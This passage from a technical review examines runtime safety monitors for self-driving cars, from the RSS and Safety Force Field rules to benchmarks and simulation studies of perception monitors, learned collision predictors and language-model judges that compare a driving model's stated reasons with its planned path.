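Nvidia's competing model, described in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019), gives every road user a "safety procedure". For a car, this means braking firmly to a stop while following the road or holding its course. The car's "claimed set" consists of all the places it could occupy, and when, if it braked at least that firmly, up to its physical limit. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must carry out their safety procedures or do something at least as good. A claimed set doesn't grow while a road user follows the procedure, so if everyone complies, the sets never overlap and no one collides.

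When one car follows another, the Safety Force Field resembles RSS. The rear car must brake before its claimed set touches the front car's, and the front car only has to avoid braking harder than the assumed maximum. The models differ more in dense traffic. RSS measures lengthwise and sideways distances separately and requires at least one of them to be safe, while the Safety Force Field considers both together. Nistér and colleagues say this allows a car to edge diagonally into a crowded lane at low speed. They say a model with separate distances cannot permit this, because the car enters its neighbour's path before it is fully ahead.

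Nvidia also leaves right of way out of the collision check and handles it in another layer of software. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light, the car must brake, whoever is at fault and even if a collision is inevitable. The check therefore doesn't need to recognise traffic lights or signs, so a mistake about right of way cannot switch off its protection. This removes one of RSS's dependencies on learned perception, but the car must still detect the pedestrian. For that, Nvidia relies on a majority vote among three or more redundant perception systems.

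The basic rule contains no response time, so each manufacturer has to work out how long its own cars take to respond and make them brake early enough to compensate. Nistér and colleagues prefer this because an outside observer can then judge all cars by the same visible behaviour. But the published rule then omits part of the safety margin, which RSS includes in its formula.

Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* objects that Nvidia never properly specifies the safety procedure, apart from one example that Mobileye considers too simple to be useful. Mobileye is a direct competitor, but the objection has some merit. Nistér and colleagues deliberately leave the procedure flexible so it can suit different roads and road users. Anyone can calculate the RSS following distance from two speeds and four parameters and find a case in which it fails, as Koopman and colleagues did. To test the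 Safety Force Field in the same way, an engineer would first have to choose a braking schedule.

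## Tests on recorded data: do monitors notice perception errors?

RSS and the Safety Force Field can keep a car away from a cyclist only if perception detects the cyclist. A perception monitor has to catch missed or mistaken detections. Researchers usually test such a monitor by running it and the network on recorded images or lidar scans that people have labelled. They then count how many of the network's errors the monitor flags and how many correct outputs it rejects.

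### Why a rule rarely catches a wrong label

A stopping-distance rule works because a second instrument can measure distance, but no simple instrument can measure whether something is a pedestrian. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) states that engineers usually cannot confirm or refute an image classifier's answer with other sensors and software free of machine learning, and that there is no known simple property that every correct label must satisfy. In interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), practitioners reported difficulty finding suitable conditions for a monitor to check.

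The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes a monitor that raises an alarm when an object flickers in and out of successive video frames, and another that learns which object sizes are normal in each part of the picture. A monitor can also check the outline a network draws around an object against lidar data. These methods catch errors of geometry or consistency, but none of them would detect a network steadily labelling a cyclist as a motorcycle in the right place and at a plausible size.

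*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that a monitor with no rule to check has to predict from examples whether the current input is safe. Most monitors for perception are therefore statistical or learned themselves, and engineers often build them from the network's own training data. Such monitors lose much of the advantage of a simple guard, and gaps in the data can affect both the network and its monitor.

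### What the monitors look for

One group of monitors looks for inputs unlike the training data. The simplest compare properties such as brightness with their usual range. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It usually rebuilds familiar images well, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. However, the autoencoder and the monitored network can learn different features from the same data, so an image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly may be easy for the monitored network.

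A network can also learn to produce its own confidence score. In the method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, the network outputs a prediction P and a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the software scores a blend of the prediction and the correct answer T:

blend = c × P + (1 − c) × T.

If the network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2 and sets its confidence, c, to 0.5, the blend gives that class 0.6, and the penalty for the error shrinks. A separate penalty for low confidence discourages the network from setting c to zero every time. The network therefore learns to set c low where errors are likely. But c is not a probability, so engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing and repeat the tests whenever they change the network.

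Another approach checks whether the network's output stays the same when the input changes slightly, as attribution-based confidence does. The main objection in the survey is the amount of computation this requires. With 100 altered copies of each image and ten images a second, the network would have to run 1,000 times a second.

Other monitors examine the network's internal values. The "outside-the-box" method works as follows:

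1. Run the trained network on its training images and record the values of the neurons in one late layer.
2. Group the records by class, such as "lorry", and divide each class into clusters of similar records.
3. For each cluster, find the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box, which engineers can enlarge by a margin.
4. In operation, read the same neurons for each new image. Accept the network's answer if the values fall inside a box for that class, and trip otherwise.

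Suppose that in one cluster of lorry images the first neuron ranged from 2.1 to 4.8 and the second from 0 to 1.3. If the network labels a new image "lorry" and the two neurons have values of 3.0 and 2.2, the second value is outside its range, so the monitor raises an alarm. The check takes only a few comparisons, but it misses any wrong answer whose internal values fall within the recorded ranges.

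Finally, engineers can train a second network on examples of the first one's errors. The speed-sign and lidar monitors below both work this way.

### The 2021 benchmark

The developers of three such monitors had reported good results, but had tested them only on objects of unknown classes. Ferreira and colleagues tested the same monitors on 79 datasets covering five kinds of unusual input:

- new classes, such as Belgian signs shown to a network trained on German ones;
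- adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause an error;
- shifts in conditions, such as snow, fog or rotation;
- noise from small sensor faults or interference;
- anomalies so severe that the image loses its meaning, such as a black frame.

The first monitor used image reconstruction, the second used the outside-the-box method, and the third, ODIN, used an adjusted version of the network's confidence. All three checked a small, traditional image classifier. When a monitor raised an alarm, the system discarded the classifier's answer.

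The researchers measured false alarms, missed detections, precision, recall and the harmonic mean of precision and recall (F1). Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that does no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. Plain accuracy can be misleading. For example, if 80% of the images are unusual, a monitor that raises an alarm on every image is 80% accurate, but its Matthews coefficient is 0.

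Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. On new classes, the scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.23, and every monitor rejected at least half of the familiar images. On adversarial inputs, the scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.19. The three monitors did not differ significantly in a statistical test across all 79 datasets.

There were exceptions, but they followed no useful pattern. The table shows the reconstruction monitor's Matthews scores on images to which the researchers added two kinds of artificial bad weather.

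| Images | Heavy snow | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| Everyday objects and animals | −0.01 | 0.47 |

On traffic signs in heavy snow, this monitor detected 71% of the altered images with no false alarms, but in heavy fog it wrongly rejected 93% of the unaltered ones. Testing it only in snow would have given a very misleading idea of its performance.

On familiar images of German signs, the classifier alone scored 0.96, and adding a monitor reduced the whole system's score to between 0.50 and 0.64. A monitor that can only discard answers cannot create new wrong ones, so the drop mostly reflects correct answers that were discarded. Discarding a correct answer can still be dangerous if the vehicle has no safe way to continue without it. The monitors also took up about 96% of the processing time for each image.

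The benchmark is limited because it tested a small classifier on randomly ordered images instead of video, and involved no vehicle. The researchers set the monitors' thresholds without using any unusual images. This is realistic, since nobody knows in advance what will turn up, but it put ODIN at a disadvantage because its developers had calibrated it with such images. The results are good evidence against trusting those three monitors as they stood in 2021, but they do not show that monitoring a network has to fail.

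### An unfamiliar input is not necessarily a wrong output

Many researchers had tested whether monitors could detect "out-of-distribution" inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong test, because detecting the model's wrong outputs matters more for safety. They call this "out-of-model-scope" detection.

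They illustrate the difference with a network that recognises animals and vehicles. It labels 93.7% of the original test images correctly. As they brighten the images in three steps, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The images don't become unfamiliar at any obvious point, and most answers are still right after the first step.

In a test with 1,000 original images and 1,000 from the first brightening step, a monitor that completely separates the two groups would get a perfect score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the monitor's effect on the network's answers.

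| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected (brightened images) | 196 | 804 |
| Accepted (original images) | 63 | 937 |

The monitor catches 76% of the errors, but about 80% of its alarms are false. It also misses all 63 errors on ordinary images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that the training data often contain images that the network gets wrong, even though those images are familiar by definition.

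Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 27 sets of unusual images with two network designs. Very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs did not show which monitor was best at detecting errors, and could give a false impression of safety. Monitors improved when the researchers removed the network's mistakes from the monitors' training data. In the outside-the-box method, for example, this keeps a van that the network mistook for a lorry from stretching the box for lorries.

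A monitor's score for detecting a network's errors applies only to that network, so developers have to measure it again after retraining, as they do coverage. A score for detecting unfamiliar inputs may stay the same after retraining, but only because it doesn't account for how the network performs.

### Training a monitor on degraded speed signs

Engineers can also create errors deliberately and train a monitor to predict them. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs. Their method has seven steps:

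1. Identify what could degrade the images. They chose haze, as from fog or spray, and blur, as from rain or grease on the lens.
2. Apply every combination of these effects to a set of clean images. Five levels of each gave 25 versions of 4,110 photographs, or 102,750 images.
3. Measure the sign reader's accuracy on each of the 25 datasets.
4. Label each dataset with a driving mode. Accuracy above 70% allowed normal driving, 40% to 70% required a lower top speed, and anything below 40% meant handing over to a person or stopping.
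5. Divide the labelled images into training and test sets.
6. Train a second network to predict the driving mode from a single image.
7. Test it on images that it has not seen.

The sign reader was 98% accurate on clean images. Fifteen of the 25 datasets fell into the normal mode, seven into the reduced-speed mode and three into the stopping mode. The monitor chose the right mode for 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for a monitor that always chose "normal".

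The result is promising, but the test was easy. The training and test images had the same two effects at the same five levels, and because the researchers split the images at random, different versions of the same photograph probably ended up in both sets. Vardal and colleagues call the experiment a simple demonstration and note that real haze and blur do not cover an image evenly.

The 92% also doesn't measure how well the monitor detects individual errors, because the label describes the sign reader's average accuracy in a given amount of haze and blur, not its answer on one image. If the sign reader is right on 75% of the images in a dataset, the correct mode is "normal", so the monitor is scored as fully correct when it raises no alarm, even though the sign reader misreads a quarter of the signs. Such a monitor is better suited to choosing a speed for the conditions than to catching one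 misread sign.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) uses the same collection of German traffic signs with a different monitor. A statistical test checks whether the input fits the training data, and if the result falls below a threshold such as 0.01, the car switches to a simpler cruise-control mode. The fallback is sensible, but the monitor again detects unfamiliar inputs, so it can miss errors on familiar signs.

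### Results from 2026

More recent tests count actual errors on more realistic tasks. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach path they had designed the network for. The second checked each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. The third was a version of outside-the-box.

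They tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. It was wrong on about 20% of the images, under a strict standard that also counted badly placed outlines as errors. The table converts their results into shares of the wrong outputs and of the correct outputs.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
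| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Outside-the-box | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance. Outside-the-box did better, but it still missed four errors in five. With all three monitors, the network was wrong on about 18% of the images that passed every check, barely less than the 20% without any monitor. Dario and colleagues correctly emphasise that the monitors complement one another, but they also conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

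The image-property monitor was much more useful when the researchers damaged the images. With the strongest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The image-property monitor caught all of these errors, while Outside-the-box caught only about 6%. But the image-property monitor also rejected nearly every image with the mildest noise, although the network was still right on 68% of them. With mild frosted blur, it caught only 19% of the errors. A simple check like this can therefore detect a badly degraded image, but it helps little when the image looks normal.

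In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a second network to predict when a lidar-based detector had missed a road user. They used nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second recordings from real roads. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in about 15% of the 6,019 test frames.

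The monitor reads two early layers of the detector, which have 384 channels in total. It reduces each channel to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. It does this for four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and the second network converts the results into a probability that the detector has missed an object.

The monitor gives a randomly chosen error frame a higher score than a randomly chosen correct frame 70.4% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 68.6% for the same method using a single frame. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, at 43.6%. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

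A score of 70.4% is informative, but not enough to control a car. The table shows what that score would mean for 1,000 frames, which is about eight minutes of driving because the recordings have two labelled frames per second.

| Share of error frames caught | Error frames caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 of 152 | 203 |
| 80% | 122 of 152 | 425 |
| 90% | 137 of 152 | 544 |
| 95% | 145 of 152 | 643 |

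The monitor would have to raise false alarms on 76% of the good frames to catch 95% of the error frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as one signal among several, not as a standalone safety mechanism. It needs very little computation, so a designer could reasonably use it to make a car slightly more cautious, but not to trigger emergency braking.

These results are better than those of 2021, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The monitors now detect real errors somewhat better than chance, but no setting in either 2026 study combines high coverage with few false alarms.

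A newer idea is to check whether the network has detected the features it needs to calculate its answer. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its "situation representation", or internal picture of the scene. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for the internal picture. Engineers first establish which meaningful internal features the network relies on. If those features are absent for a new image, the system discards the answer, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. This is closer than the outside-the-box method to checking the reason for an answer, but a network could still have the right features and miscalculate the position from them.

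### Maps and position as a second source

A map can supply some of the independent evidence that a camera network lacks. Suppose a car has a satellite position and a map of every traffic light. The guard can reject a detection where the map has no light, and the car can slow down where the map has a light but the network reports none. Like the position check in the runway experiment, this guard is a plain rule that needs no machine learning and does not depend on the network's training data.

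In a table of claims that a developer might make, Bloomfield and colleagues include the claim that such a GPS guard reduces false detections of traffic lights by 80%. The figure is an example of a plausible claim, not a measurement, and they describe the claims in these tables as "rather speculative".

They mention a test in which a system combining a camera network, GPS and a map correctly identified every traffic light. They derive another example claim from this test, that the system identifies 95% of the lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60% confidence. This claim is weak, since a test of only about 18 lights without a miss would support it. The claim also concerns the combined system and does not show how many false detections the map removed.

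The position check in the runway experiment is a guard that uses outside information. It caught 4.6 of the 20.2 percentage points of error and needlessly rejected another 15.9% of all images. The check used exact positions stored with the synthetic images, and a real satellite receiver would add errors. A traffic-light map could do much better, or at least fail for different reasons, because it checks the network's actual answer, while this guard checked only whether the aircraft was where the network was meant to work.

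A map can show that a junction has a light, but not whether the light is red, and it does not include pedestrians. If roadworks add a temporary light, a guard that relies on the map would reject a correct detection, which is more dangerous than accepting a false one. Designers could avoid this by letting the map add caution but never remove it, though the guard would then no longer reduce false detections. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore require evidence that the map stays up to date. For fixed objects, a map can let designers rely less on the network, but they then rely on the people who maintain the map.

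### Would the alarm have come in time?

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) points out that a monitor must predict a safety violation early enough for the system or its user to prevent it. Most scores on recorded data count frames or images, so they don't measure whether the prediction comes early enough.

A monitor that catches fewer perception errors can still be better at preventing a crash. In the first example, a car approaches a stopped lorry at 25 metres per second and needs about 65 metres to stop. Suppose its network misses the lorry in ten successive frames, half a second apart, starting at 120 metres. One monitor trips on the last five frames, catching 50% of the errors, but its first alarm comes at 57.5 metres, so the car brakes too late and hits the lorry at about 9 metres per second. Another monitor catches only 10% of the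 errors because it trips just once, at 95 metres, but the car avoids the crash if that alarm makes it brake to a stop.

Yatbaz and colleagues also tested whether their monitor could predict errors in later frames. A version of it scored 69.7% for frames half a second ahead and 68.7% for frames 1.5 seconds ahead, almost as high as for the current frame. Some of this may reflect persistent errors rather than early warning, because a detector that is already missing a pedestrian will often still be missing the same pedestrian 1.5 seconds later. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they did not measure how long before the start of an error the alarm came.

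Vardal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms in a row to reduce false warnings. But at two frames a second, requiring three would mean this car travelled another 25 metres before the warning.

The importance of an error also depends on the situation. If a network mistakes a tree for a street lamp, the car may drive as before, but a missed pedestrian can be fatal. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes research in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. A monitor could therefore catch most errors in a recording and still miss the few that would cause a crash.

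A recording also doesn't change when the monitor raises an alarm. If the car had braked at the first alarm, every later image would have been different, and the driver behind might have had to brake too. Haq and colleagues, cited in the survey, found safety violations in simulation that tests on recorded data had not revealed.

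## Simulated driving: what happens when the monitor intervenes

In a simulator, the car can brake when the monitor raises an alarm, so researchers can count crashes instead of flagged frames. They can also repeat the same drive with and without the monitor, which isn't possible on a real road.

### A safer driver in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. The network turned camera images directly into driving commands and was rewarded for good driving. They saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. Their safety monitor was ordinary software with its own lidar. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was closing on an object ahead, and braked if the remaining distance was too short.

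Each of the five controllers drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random variations of each. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the whole town, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The car's top speed was 50 km/h.

The researchers first let the controller drive without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination, and recorded the controller's commands. They then replayed the commands with the monitor running. They logged the monitor's alarms but didn't let it brake until the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If it had braked earlier at a false alarm, the car might never have met the same danger, and the two runs would not have been comparable.

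The table gives the results in traffic with twice as many vehicles.

| Controller | Crashes per 100 km, alone | Coverage | Crashes per 100 km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 96 | 71% | 28 |
| C2 | 69 | 75% | 17 |
| C3 | 76 | 71% | 22 |
| C4 | 79 | 73% | 21 |
| C5 | 51 | 60% | 20 |

Over 100 km, C2 crashed 69 times on its own and C5 crashed 51 times, or 26% less often. With the same monitor added to both, C5 crashed 18% more often than C2 (20 times versus 17), because the monitor prevented 52 of C2's crashes but only 31 of C5's. Much of what the network had learned was how to avoid crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. For example, a lidar monitor can easily handle a car stopped straight ahead, and a network probably learns to avoid one early in training.

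That explains why coverage fell, but not why the car became less safe. If C5 had only stopped having some of C2's crashes, the monitor would have missed at most 17 crashes per 100 km. It missed 20, so C5 must also have got into dangerous situations that C2 had not. Terrosi and colleagues do not identify those situations. Perhaps C5, the better driver, got further along its route before its first crash and so reached places that C2 never did.

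With the monitor, C5 did 4% to 18% worse than C2 across the four traffic levels. A developer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed the same coverage for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual average of 0.174.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the estimates here are rough. Each controller drove 600 scenarios per traffic level, with at most one crash in each. With up to 600 crashes, a fall in coverage from 75% to 60% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 18% rise in crashes at a single traffic level could be, because chance would produce a difference that large at least one time in ten. Crashes rose at all four levels, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the levels shared the same 150 routes and so are not independent.

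The controller was also very immature, and even C5 alone crashed every 2 to 3.5 kilometres. The researchers studied only one course of training, and they offer the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of its frequency. Showing that it can occur is enough to refute a safety argument that simply assumes constant coverage.

The monitor also could not cause a crash in this design, because false alarms never applied the brakes. With vehicle traffic doubled, the share of time steps with a false alarm rose from 0.4% with C1 to 0.8% with C5. At ten steps a second, 0.8% is nearly five such steps a minute. The alarms probably came in clusters, but a car that braked for each cluster would still endanger the drivers behind it. Terrosi and colleagues add that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely if the monitor did not trip halfway through. In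 a real car, this would be another way for training to increase the crash rate.

A Simplex proof would prevent such surprises only for the hazards its rule covers. This monitor checked only for objects in front of the car, so its coverage would have been lower for a controller with a larger share of side crashes, even if the monitor worked correctly.

### Five kinds of monitor around one planner

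*AutoAgent0* (2026) compares RSS with several other monitors around the same learned planner, SparseDriveV2. This planner takes images from six cameras, scores many possible paths and chooses the best. The researchers left it unchanged and ran it in CARLA on 80 pairs of routes. One route in each pair was of a familiar kind, and the other added something unusual, such as animals crossing the road. They tested these monitors:

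- RSS, which asked for braking when the car was too close to another road user;
- predictive control, which calculated the next few seconds of acceleration that would keep clear of other road users, with a second version that could also steer;
- an uncertainty monitor, which slowed the car when the planner gave several paths similar scores for three updates in a row;
- an adaptation of AESOP, an earlier system in which a language model chooses between driving on and stopping when the scene looks abnormal;
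- AutoAgent0 itself, in which a language model chooses a way out when the planner's paths all fail a set of rules.

A route counted as a success only if the car finished it without a collision, a timeout or a serious traffic violation. The driving score gave partial credit. It was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation.

| System | Success, familiar routes | Success, unusual routes | Average driving score |
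|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 75.0% | 52.5% | 66.7 |
| RSS | 66.2% | 45.0% | 69.5 |
| Predictive control, speed only | 55.0% | 42.5% | 67.7 |
| Predictive control, with steering | 65.0% | 47.5% | 62.7 |
| Uncertainty monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% | 67.6 |
| AESOP (adapted) | 52.5% | 45.0% | 51.0 |
| AutoAgent0 | 82.5% | 85.0% | 80.7 |

Every monitor except AutoAgent0 reduced the share of successful routes. RSS raised the driving score by about 3 points but cut successes by 8 percentage points, probably because the car had fewer or milder accidents but got stuck more often. With the settings used here, including a one-second response time, RSS requires a gap of about 34 metres (2.5 seconds of driving) behind a car doing 50 km/h, and few streets in a busy town leave that much room. In one example with predictive control, the car braked correctly for an obstacle and then stayed behind it until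 time ran out.

RSS could not brake the car on its own, however. A monitor's proposal replaced the planner's path only if it passed a rule check and scored higher than that path. When animals crossed the road in one test, RSS proposed braking, but the planner's path scored higher and the car drove on. It braked later, but not in time to prevent a collision.

Such an outcome is easy to reproduce with the scoring rule. A path scores zero if the software forecasts that it will soon lead to a collision. Otherwise it can score up to 12 points: 5 for avoiding near-collisions, 5 for progress and 2 for staying in its lane. Suppose the planner's path passes dangerously close to another vehicle but keeps up its speed and stays in its lane. It scores 0 + 5 + 2 = 7. Stopping on the spot also scores 7, from 5 + 0 + 2. Stopping replaces the planner's path only if it scores higher, so the car follows the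 planner's path. The designers prevented this for near-collisions with pedestrians by setting the whole score to zero.

Mobileye's definition of RSS makes the proper response compulsory. The figures in the table measure RSS when the car could reject that response, so they are weak evidence about RSS as a safety monitor. The comparison also used only one run per route and does not report collisions separately for each monitor.

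The uncertainty monitor failed for a different reason. In a test with a pedestrian standing in the lane, its warning did not last the three updates needed to trigger an intervention, and the car hit the pedestrian. RSS and speed-only predictive control prevented that collision. On unusual routes, where a warning of uncertainty should have been most useful, the uncertainty monitor had the lowest success rate.

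### What the language model added

AutoAgent0 has three parts. A second perception system uses lidar, radar and a camera to list surrounding objects. A fixed set of rules then checks the planner's paths against that list, using the score described above. If every path fails, a language model uses the camera images to pick one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left. Ordinary software turns the choice into exact paths, and the same rules check them before the car moves. If three attempts fail, the car brakes.

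The researchers added the parts one at a time on the full set of 200 routes.

| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Rule check, braking if every path fails | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| Better object list added | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| Language model chooses a manoeuvre | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Same, with the simulator's exact object list | 0.110 | 90.3% |

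The rules and the brakes prevented most of the collisions. Adding the language model nearly tripled the remaining collisions, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, because the car now tried to get past obstacles instead of stopping behind them, but the car also finished many more routes. Choosing the manoeuvre at random gave a success rate of only 73%, so the model's choices did help. For a designer who cares mainly about collisions, though, the version without the language model is the best in the table.

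The strictness of the rules had a similar effect. In a smaller test on 34 routes, the car had two collisions and ran out of time on two routes at the normal threshold. At the strictest setting, it had no collisions but ran out of time on 12.

The researchers identify perception as the main remaining bottleneck. This is true of successful routes, but using an exact list of objects removed only about a quarter of the remaining collisions. The rest must have had other causes, such as wrong forecasts of how other road users would move or gaps in the rules. The rules for this planner, for example, checked only the end of each path against the map, so a path could leave the road in the middle and still pass.

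AutoAgent0 makes the car depend less on the planner but more on a learned detector and a language model. Engineers could verify only the fixed rules by conventional means, and those rules depend on an accurate object list.

### A braking rule that stopped the car too often

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and text, such as a navigation instruction, and produce driving commands or a path. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors on one such model, LMDrive, over 16 CARLA routes in eight towns, and repeated every test five times.

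The first monitor applied a simple and widely used rule, braking hard whenever the time to collision (the distance to an object divided by the closing speed) fell below two seconds. On a retrained version of LMDrive, this cut the driving score from 32.5 to 22.0 and the share of the route completed from 45% to 34%. The car kept braking unnecessarily and starting again until the simulator ended the run because the car was blocking the road.

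The monitor made the car drive less and also lowered its infraction score, where 1 means no violations, from 0.75 to 0.66, even though a car that drives less has fewer chances to break rules. Li and colleagues do not report what share of the interventions were false alarms, and another threshold might have worked better.

With a two-second threshold, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h brakes from 28 metres away, which is not unreasonable. But in a town, a car often has a short time to collision with something it is about to steer around, such as a parked van on a bend. A rule that only compares distance and speed cannot distinguish between these cases.

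### Does the path match the command?

The second monitor compared the model's path with its navigation command. It tripped if the command was to turn left and the path did not bend at least 20 degrees to the left before the junction, or if the car applied power for a second and a half without moving. As in the Simplex architecture, the recovery action handed control to a rule-based driver, in this case CARLA's own, for at least a second.

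Neither check tripped in 96 logged runs, possibly because the model always followed its commands. The car still completed less than half of its route on average, because of problems that the monitor did not check for.

Even so, the monitor may have made the driving worse. The software around it limited steering to 80% of the maximum and power to 90%, whether or not a guard had tripped. Without other changes, this made almost no difference. But Li and colleagues also improved the model's driving by rewriting its text input, so that "turn left" and "watch out for pedestrians" became an instruction to turn left but first yield to a pedestrian 5 metres away. This raised the driving score from 32.5 to 40.5, but adding the monitor lowered it to 35.7.

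Their explanation is that the better-informed model steered more sharply to avoid hazards, and the limit cut these manoeuvres short. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with the limit removed, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly. If they are right, this is another form of the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found, in which a monitor that did no harm with the original driver starts to do harm when the driver improves.

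### Does the path match the stated reason?

Some newer models also write a short explanation before they produce a path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) asked whether a monitor could use that explanation as a specification. They ran Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia, in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. For each of 150 situations, they collected the explanation and the path planned for the next 6.4 seconds.

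People first judged the explanations and found a third of them unreliable, usually because they described something that the camera images did not support. One explanation justified keeping a distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Explanations of routine driving, such as keeping in lane, were reliable more often than explanations of lane changes, of which only 16 of 42 were reliable.

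Twenty-six of the 100 reliable explanations did not match the path. Mismatches were a useful warning sign, since 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

The monitor uses a second model, the judge, to score from 1 to 5 how well the explanation matches the path, and trips at 1 or 2. The judge does much better if it also receives the path's position relative to the lane. In one case, the explanation was "nudge left", and the car moved 1.5 metres to the left relative to the lane. But the road curved to the right, so the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading, which looks like a contradiction without the lane position.

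The table compares this monitor with two that do not use the explanation. It gives results for the most accurate judge, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms on safe paths (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 |
| Unfamiliar camera image (SelfOracle) | 3 | 16 |
| Explanation against path, without lane data | 5 | 28 |
| Explanation against path, with lane data | 7 | 18 |

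These differences are uncertain because they are based on only nine unsafe paths. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from more hazardous scenes, the monitor with lane data flagged 7, no more than the version without it.

The test was also easier than real use because people had already removed the unreliable explanations. Those 50 cases contained 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the whole collection. A car would need another monitor to recognise unreliable explanations, which Yu and colleagues leave for future work.

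The explanation and the path also come from the same network, so if it overlooks a cyclist, both will leave the cyclist out. The method can detect when the model fails to follow its own plan, but not when it follows a bad one. Across the two sets, 7 of the 24 unsafe paths matched their explanations.

Speed is another obstacle, since the model produces a new path ten times a second. One judge took a median of 3.75 seconds per path, in which time the model would produce about 38 more. A specialised model that returns only probabilities took a tenth of a second, but it raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe paths. For a third judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%. No alarm changed how the car drove in any of these tests.

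### Collision predictors that update themselves

The monitor can also be a learned model. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) uses a small neural network to predict whether the car will crash within three seconds. The network is designed for Baidu's Apollo, a driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. It reads the messages that pass between these modules over the last five time steps, so it can detect a mismatch between, say, a predicted path and a planned one.

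After its first training, the predictor improves itself in a loop:

1. It reviews the simulated drives so far and measures its error on each.
2. The software picks a past drive. If the predictor made large or very uneven errors on similar drives, the software is more likely to create a close variant, and otherwise it creates a new drive at random.
3. Apollo drives the new scenario in CARLA, which shows whether a crash follows.
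4. After every 20 new drives, the predictor trains again on the enlarged collection.

Cheng and colleagues ran this loop for six hours of simulation in each of two settings, a motorway where vehicles cut in and a junction without protected turns. They adjusted every monitor to raise false alarms on about 5% of safe frames. For each monitor, the table gives the share of frames in the three seconds before a crash that triggered an alarm.

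| Monitor | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0% | 2% |
| Time to collision | 0% | 35% |
| EvoEye, before updating itself | 49% | 65% |
| EvoEye, after updating itself | 56% | 75% |

The loop helped more than spending the same six hours on random scenarios or on a search for crashes. Of the frames that the first version missed, the updated version caught 31% on the motorway and 48% at the junction.

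The RSS result should be interpreted with caution. A vehicle that cuts in too closely violates the RSS distance at once, so a correct check should trip before most such crashes. Cheng and colleagues do not list the RSS parameters they used. The limit on false alarms may also have kept the check from tripping, since RSS's worst-case rule flags many situations that do not lead to a crash.

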